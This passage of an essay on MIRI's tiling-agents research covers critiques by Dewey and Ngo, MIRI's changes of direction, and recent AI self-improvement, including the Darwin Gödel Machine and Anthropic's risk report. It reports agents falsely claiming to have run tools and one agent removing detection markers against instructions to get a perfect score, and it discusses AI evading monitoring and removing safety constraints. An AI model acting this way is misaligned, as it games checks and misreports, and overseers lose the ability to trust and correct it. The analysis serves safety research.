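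This argument may well be right, and referees do tend to reward difficulty. But if hard results are a sign of confusion, easy ones look obvious, and the benefit lies in how other researchers think afterwards, an outsider has very little to check. MIRI needed another way to show progress, and in 2016 Soares hoped that a record of solved problems would eventually provide one.

The advisers had their own leanings. Steinhardt had argued with Fallenstein about Löb's theorem three years earlier, and all four advisers had just co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed a research programme based on machine learning. These leanings don't make them wrong, but their agreement was less independent than four separate judgements would be. A panel like this can establish what well-informed people believed in 2016 and which objections MIRI could answer, but not how AI would develop, which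 most of the disagreement depended on.

### Dewey's estimates

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published an assessment in 2017 after spending about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. He covered all of highly reliable agent design, not just tiling, and thought the best argument for it was the general value of knowing what you are doing. On this argument, people who cannot describe how an AI should reason will probably make mistakes in building one, and some of those mistakes could be disastrous.

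Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and the standard theories of decision-making were unsatisfactory, for much the same reasons. But he put the chance that the research would significantly help people build safe AI at only about 20 per cent, even if it became highly mature and nobody did much else. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after accounting for other safety research, because he thought something else would solve the problem in roughly half of the cases where a mature theory would help.

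His main reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, though two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. In theory, one might describe a neural network as an approximation of ideal prediction, but he doubted that this would help anyone understand how the network fails. The approximations might also need too much computing power, or lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

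He also noted that few AI researchers had become advocates of the work. He knew this sort of evidence could mislead, because he was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in philosophical decision theory, yet few professional philosophers championed it. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication for that. He didn't apply the same explanation to the rest of the agenda, because he knew of a few philosophers who had studied MIRI's decision theory seriously and thought well of it, but of no equivalent group in AI.

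Dewey's alternative was to train AI systems to reason as people do, using human examples and feedback. Such a system could then reach a harmful decision only through a series of steps that people approve of. It could also learn to check with people when it was unsure. Dewey admitted that his argument was loose, and that it might be much harder to use learned rules to build a safe AI far beyond human ability. If people did need a deeper theory, he expected at least some failures in earlier systems to reveal this in time.

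Even at a 10 per cent chance that MIRI's researchers were right, he wanted somebody to continue the work. Few other funders would pay for it, and he respected the researchers enough to think that putting the chance as low as 1 per cent would be a mistake. He thought MIRI was already about the right size.

Soares replied that the summary was decent but made MIRI sound too worried about tiny errors. He expected most serious flaws to produce an AI that didn't work, or one so obviously unsafe that nobody would use it. He was more concerned about choices that look small at the time but are very hard to undo. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still causing security holes decades later. For a precedent, he preferred his earlier comparison with probability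 theory to one with AIXI, which he thought had limited influence because it combined ideas the field already used.

Soares also took some of the blame for the misunderstandings. Dewey had begun by asking which specific failure would occur if programmers did not understand logical uncertainty, and Soares had tried to answer, although MIRI did not choose its problems that way. MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with many different failures. Another participant in the discussion found it hard to imagine a fairer hearing than MIRI had received. If 100 hours had not convinced someone as sympathetic as Dewey, this critic thought, the more likely explanation was that the research was not very good.

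Soares thought that most of his disagreement with the advisers was over two questions, neither of which has much to do with tiling. He was more pessimistic than they were about making advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also expected less difficulty than they did in using basic research to change what kind of AI people would build first.

### Whether rationality has a precise theory

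In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggested that a deeper assumption, which he called "realism about rationality", divided the two sides. He explained it by comparing momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but nobody can write a simple formula for a particular organism's fitness, which depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be more like momentum. Ngo thought it was probably more like fitness, and he linked his doubts about MIRI's kind of research to this view.

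Studying an ideal agent with unlimited computing power makes sense if intelligence is like momentum, because real agents are then rough versions of that ideal. If intelligence is like fitness, there may be no single ideal for real agents to approximate, and Soares's argument about heuristics is much weaker.

Demski disliked the comparison. He said that he saw rationality as closer to fitness, but that this made little difference to whether rationality was worth understanding. Biologists were right to want a theory of evolution, he argued, even though it gave them no formula for fitness. Another participant answered that precise theories support much more ambitious engineering. Someone who wants to know how antidepressants work will learn more by studying the drugs' effects on animals than by refining the mathematics of fitness.

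Ngo then restated his objection. He agreed that a theory of intelligence was worth looking for, but doubted that people would find it by studying the limiting case of unlimited computing power. He argued that Darwin did not discover evolution by imagining an organism with infinitely many offspring, and that it isn't clear "perfect fitness" means anything. "Perfect rationality", he suggested, might be equally meaningless. Demski partly agreed. He thought MIRI had inherited the perfect reasoner from standard decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. He saw logical induction as a step in that direction because it made the ideal reasoner more limited.

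Only some arguments for the research need a precise theory. Issa Rice and David Manheim distinguished four arguments in 2022: the work might have useful by-products, clear up confusion, allow people to specify a safe AI exactly, or help them predict how advanced systems will behave. A theory as imprecise as that of evolutionary fitness could produce by-products and clear up confusion, but it could not support exact specification and would make reliable prediction difficult. MIRI's researchers mostly defended tiling as a way to clear up confusion, while Dewey's strongest objections apply to theories that people hope to use in building or predicting real systems. This partly explains why they talked past each other.

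In 2025 Ngo wrote that his position had shifted dramatically and that he now endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised. He was commenting on *Agent foundations*, a post in which Alex_Altair (2025) found it hard even to think of experiments relevant to such work, because powerful agents do not exist yet. An anonymous critic replied that people and current AI models are both at least partly agents, and that researchers can experiment on the models cheaply. The critic asked why anyone should expect a theory of agency to apply to the first powerful AI if it does not apply to people or current models.

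## Evidence from observation: what became of the research and of AI systems

Much of the disagreement between MIRI and its reviewers in 2016 came from differing forecasts about AI. Ten years later, people can compare those forecasts with what happened to the research and with how companies build AI systems.

### MIRI's changes of direction

Soon after the reviews, MIRI started to explore new research directions while continuing to work on agent foundations, its name for theoretical work that included tiling, according to the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. In 2015, it had raised the idea of running several programmes at once when it could support a larger team. A changed view of the strategic landscape also contributed to the shift.

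By MIRI's own assessment, tiling research was not going badly at the time. *2018 Research Plans and Predictions* (2018) compares MIRI's progress with its earlier forecasts. In 2016 MIRI had expected little progress on Vingean reflection and a good deal on value learning (getting an AI to learn what people want) and error tolerance (keeping an AI safe when its designers have made mistakes). The opposite happened. MIRI then grouped most of the three topics together as "robust delegation", and admitted that this made its forecasts look better than they were, because the errors cancelled out. MIRI's assessment of its own work doesn't show that the progress mattered, but it does make it less likely that MIRI turned elsewhere because work on trust between agents had stalled.

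MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the new directions and invited software engineers to join. The aim was "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. The older theoretical research had the same aim, according to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019). MIRI also decided to keep most new results private by default, so outsiders cannot judge what the programme found. Agent foundations research continued alongside the new work, and late in 2018 MIRI still expected a paper on tiling agents from Soares.

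The new programme did not last. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), MIRI reported limited progress and said that its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. In a statement included there, Soares wrote more bluntly that the new directions had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main effort.

That admission was about the failure of the engineering-heavy programme of 2017, not about tiling. MIRI told a reader who had misunderstood this that it was still pursuing agent foundations. The public research that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 was theoretical, including Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), which announced the cutback, also belatedly noted the journal version of Critch's work on Löb's theorem with limited proofs.

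MIRI made a larger change in 2024, when it put policy work and public communication ahead of research because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

### One researcher still at work

Late in 2024 Demski advertised a project on tiling through AI Safety Camp, a part-time programme for people who want to try safety research. He wrote that he knew of no one else who was still working on the problem. He was not paid to run the project, and he asked readers to support his work through Patreon. Participants would spend ten hours a week on it from January to April 2025. His draft with Hsia and Rapoport, which contains the theorems on updateless agents, dates from the middle of that period.

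Demski thought that short timelines explained part of the decline. Tiling results were still very theoretical, and he thought they were a long way from yielding concrete advice that wasn't already obvious. He could even imagine researchers solving the whole problem for agents with limited computing power and learning little about how people can trust AI. Such a solution would mainly cover one AI trusting another when someone has already specified precisely what the AI values. People don't know their own values that precisely, and may not describe the world in the same terms as a machine.

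He has since gone back to the more basic question of how to compare decision theories. While planning his next theorem, he kept thinking of friends who did not accept updateless decision theory, so he wrote an essay on the question. In his proposal, a decision problem works like a test program. It calls the agent's decision procedure, perhaps several times, and records how well the agent does. The test is "calibrated" for an agent if the agent's beliefs match what happens to agents like it.

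In one of Demski's examples, smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so smokers get cancer more often. An agent that always smokes because it knows smoking is harmless would do so with or without the lesion, so the statistics about smokers don't apply to it. If this agent is set up to believe that they do, it has false beliefs about itself, and Demski thinks it unfair to mark the agent down for acting on them.

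Updateless agents do well by this standard, but he concedes that they need a fixed set of starting beliefs, and that nobody is sure what those should be for a real agent or which mathematical facts they should include.

### Why the work declined

The decline alone doesn't show that the method was wrong, because a research line can also shrink when somebody solves the problem, when it turns out not to be a problem, or when time or people run out.

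Nobody has solved the tiling problem, although probabilistic reasoning removed the original obstacle. This may have made the topic somewhat less urgent, but Demski accepts that result and still has a list of open problems, so it can't be the whole explanation.

The research was clearly short of people. MIRI had three researchers in 2015 and by 2018 was mainly seeking engineers. Demski also mentioned many unpublished results and ideas, so newcomers could not learn the field from published work alone. But the shortage arose partly because researchers avoid topics they don't expect to yield results.

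Lack of time is the best-supported explanation, since MIRI and Demski both gave it as a reason. But it excuses the method less than it seems to, because the case for starting with unlimited computing power assumed that there would be time to find the idealised solution and then a practical one. If there wasn't, the method was the wrong choice for people who wanted to make the first powerful AI safe, even if the theory is sound and will eventually be useful.

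Twelve years of work produced some theorems but, by Demski's account, very little that an engineer could use. This could be because idealised agents were the wrong thing to study, or because only a handful of people were working on a difficult problem. Computer chess took 47 years with many more people. The research's decline alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so it should count only modestly against MIRI's approach.

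### AI that helps to build its successors

The record of AI systems is more informative. Soares imagined a programmer from the future and thought it unlikely that the programmer would describe the AI as just a big neural network. So far, that description would be correct. Companies train their leading models on huge amounts of data and then by trial and error, rather than deriving them from axioms.

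These models now do much of the work on the next ones. OpenAI described this in a September 2026 post called *Research acceleration*. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, highlighted the post's main chart, which shows the daily cost of the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents. The figure was close to nothing in February, about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Spending is a poor measure of results, but a fourfold increase in two months suggests that OpenAI finds the agents useful.

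Anthropic gave a similar account of its own models in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which described "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The company was worried enough to quietly make the public model less helpful to outsiders working on frontier AI, but reversed the policy after researchers objected. By October, one of its critics was complaining, among other things, that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treated this use of Claude as ordinary business.

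METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, drew on a great deal of private data from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) read the assessment as showing that AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress. He concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought, but he became less sure that progress would then keep accelerating.

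The models write code and run experiments for their successors, but people at the company still decide whether to train a new model and what to do with it. None of this quite matches the tiling problem, in which the program has to make that decision itself, as the bakery's delivery program did.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A system from 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine, comes closer. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues named it after a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Zhang and colleagues thought such proofs were impossible in practice for most changes, so they used tests instead.

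Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that have scored well and have few descendants. That agent looks at records of tasks it failed, proposes an improvement and edits its own program. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes has excellent descendants.

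After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software bugs, up from 20 per cent at the start. On a second set, covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 31 per cent. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to try several solutions and choose between them.

No agent in the archive had to trust its successor. The bakery could also do without trust by running the replacement program on last month's orders and keeping it if more of the bread arrives by seven. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to this test, because nobody is claiming that the program's proofs are reliable.

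The experiment avoids the tiling problem in another way too. The language model and the outer program that chose and scored agents stayed the same throughout, so the agents could change how they worked but not how they were scored. Zhang and colleagues also kept them in a sealed environment, where a bad rewrite wasted only a little computing time. Those precautions were sensible, but they mean that the experiment tested self-improvement under supervision, whereas an agent in charge of its own successors could also change how they are scored.

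A smaller experiment with the same system shows why that matters. Agents sometimes falsely claimed to have run a tool, so Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce this and used special markers in the records to detect it. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although it had been instructed not to. People discovered this by reading the record of changes. As in the failure that tiling researchers feared from quantilisers, a safeguard disappeared in a rewrite. But the cause was a flawed score, a familiar problem in machine learning, and people could diagnose it without a theory of self-trust.

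### What companies offer in place of a proof

Anthropic has explained in unusual detail why it trusts its models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. The part on misalignment, meaning models with aims their makers did not intend, is the most formal of the three, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out. That part divides its argument into eight claims.

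One claim is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive bad aims that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models and of training processes it designed to be adversarial, an examination of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Other claims, about what would happen if this one were wrong, rely on monitoring, sealed environments, and reviews of the changes that models make to code.

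This is an informal version of Vingean reflection. Anthropic can't predict everything a new model will do, so it reasons about where the model came from and how similar models have behaved. None of the eight claims is a theorem about trust between agents. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so a model has commented on the case for trusting models like itself. Soares would presumably have called that asking an unreliable reasoner to check reliable reasoning, though the review does little harm as long as people don't depend on it.

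METR reviewed the argument in October. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

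The argument also depends on what the models can do. Anthropic's first claim is that they are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It acknowledges as limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get bigger. Such a claim can stop being true as models improve. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

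Better tests may not replace that reassurance. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. The agent that removed the markers is a small example of this problem.

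### How each side reads the record

Critics mainly point out that AI systems improve themselves and help build better ones even though no one has solved the tiling problem. Christiano expected ordinary judgement and testing to be enough to get researchers to human-level AI, and so far they have been. The serious incidents of recent years came from flawed training and weak containment, and the theory of proof-based agents did not help anyone prevent them.

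MIRI's defenders can reply that they expected people to build powerful systems they didn't understand and to run out of good reasons for trusting them, not that a real AI would get stuck on Löb's theorem. Cotra's account of the evidence fits that expectation well. Demski argued that if an AI would remove its safety constraints when it got the chance, the people running it are in effect fighting it and have to make sure it never gets the chance.

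In the comments on Demski's project, a reader suggested, as a compromise, that researchers could accept a fixed top level, such as a training algorithm that the AI cannot change, and let everything below it become very powerful. The reader thought that current deep learning fitted this description, and that guarantees might be easier to find for such a system than for one that can rewrite itself completely. Demski was more pessimistic. He argued that if researchers don't know what algorithm a trained network has learned, they can't rule out that it contains something like an agent with its own opinions about self-improvement, and fixing the training algorithm would not constrain that agent. He added that guarantees about what a system eventually converges to are not much use, because interesting systems take too long to converge.

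The critics have the stronger argument about method. The gap in the evidence that Cotra described is a good reason to seek a better understanding of AI systems, but not a reason to start by assuming unlimited computing power. Better tools for examining the inside of a trained network could fill the gap, and so could monitoring that has been shown to work. But the critics' evidence comes only from systems that people could still supervise. The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that testing can replace proof when mistakes do little harm and someone outside the system evaluates the results, whereas the tiling problem has always concerned cases where neither condition holds.

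### Whether machine proofs revive the method

Theory may now take much less work than it did when MIRI gave it up. Demski complained that AI models ought to be useful for work on tiling but made up proofs. He called them worse than useless because they produced answers that looked good at the expense of correct ones. He suspected that the models had a lot of unused ability, and that a more honest model could help with any technical branch of AI safety.

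A program that checks proofs removes much of that difficulty. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems in the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Nobody has to trust the model that wrote a proof of this kind, because a proof checker can verify it. Fallenstein and Soares's agent also checked proofs from an unreliable source, but it ran into trouble when it had to prove that its own system's proofs were reliable. Mathematicians can use a checker without proving that the checker's system is reliable.

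Some open questions related to tiling are precise enough to delegate now. One is whether Demski's axioms for the probabilistic version of Payor's lemma are consistent with the rest of probability theory. Another is whether the corrected form of joint AIXI learns to predict well in environments that involve chance. Either question could be answered in days.

But a proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Someone who asked a model to prove that an agent can trust its successor would probably get a valid proof, since suitable assumptions are easy to find. The theorem about UDT 1.1 was an example of this. Yudkowsky's warning sign, a paper that was too easy to write, is also less useful when a machine can easily produce most proofs. Demski thought his project had several concrete goals that people could approach as ordinary mathematics. He also thought new tiling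 theorems need new ideas, which take philosophical skill.

In a discussion with Demski, a reader thought it feasible to build AI that is extremely good at proving theorems, and perhaps at turning conjectures into formal statements, but was much more pessimistic about finding good formal ways to describe ideas in the first place. Demski answered that somebody has to come up with new concepts, but also has to formalise them and find the right proofs. He compared AI's possible share of this work to robots doing the heavy lifting in a job.

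Quick proofs might still make it less necessary to choose the right concepts at the start. A researcher who can find out in an afternoon that a formalism leads nowhere can try a hundred, whereas MIRI's researchers sometimes spent a year on one.

That would help only if somebody can recognise which formalism is worth keeping, and Demski's experience suggests this is now the harder part. In his essay on decision theories, he wrote that he had plenty of ideas for improving on his theorems, but that the difficulty was narrowing them down to an achievable next step.
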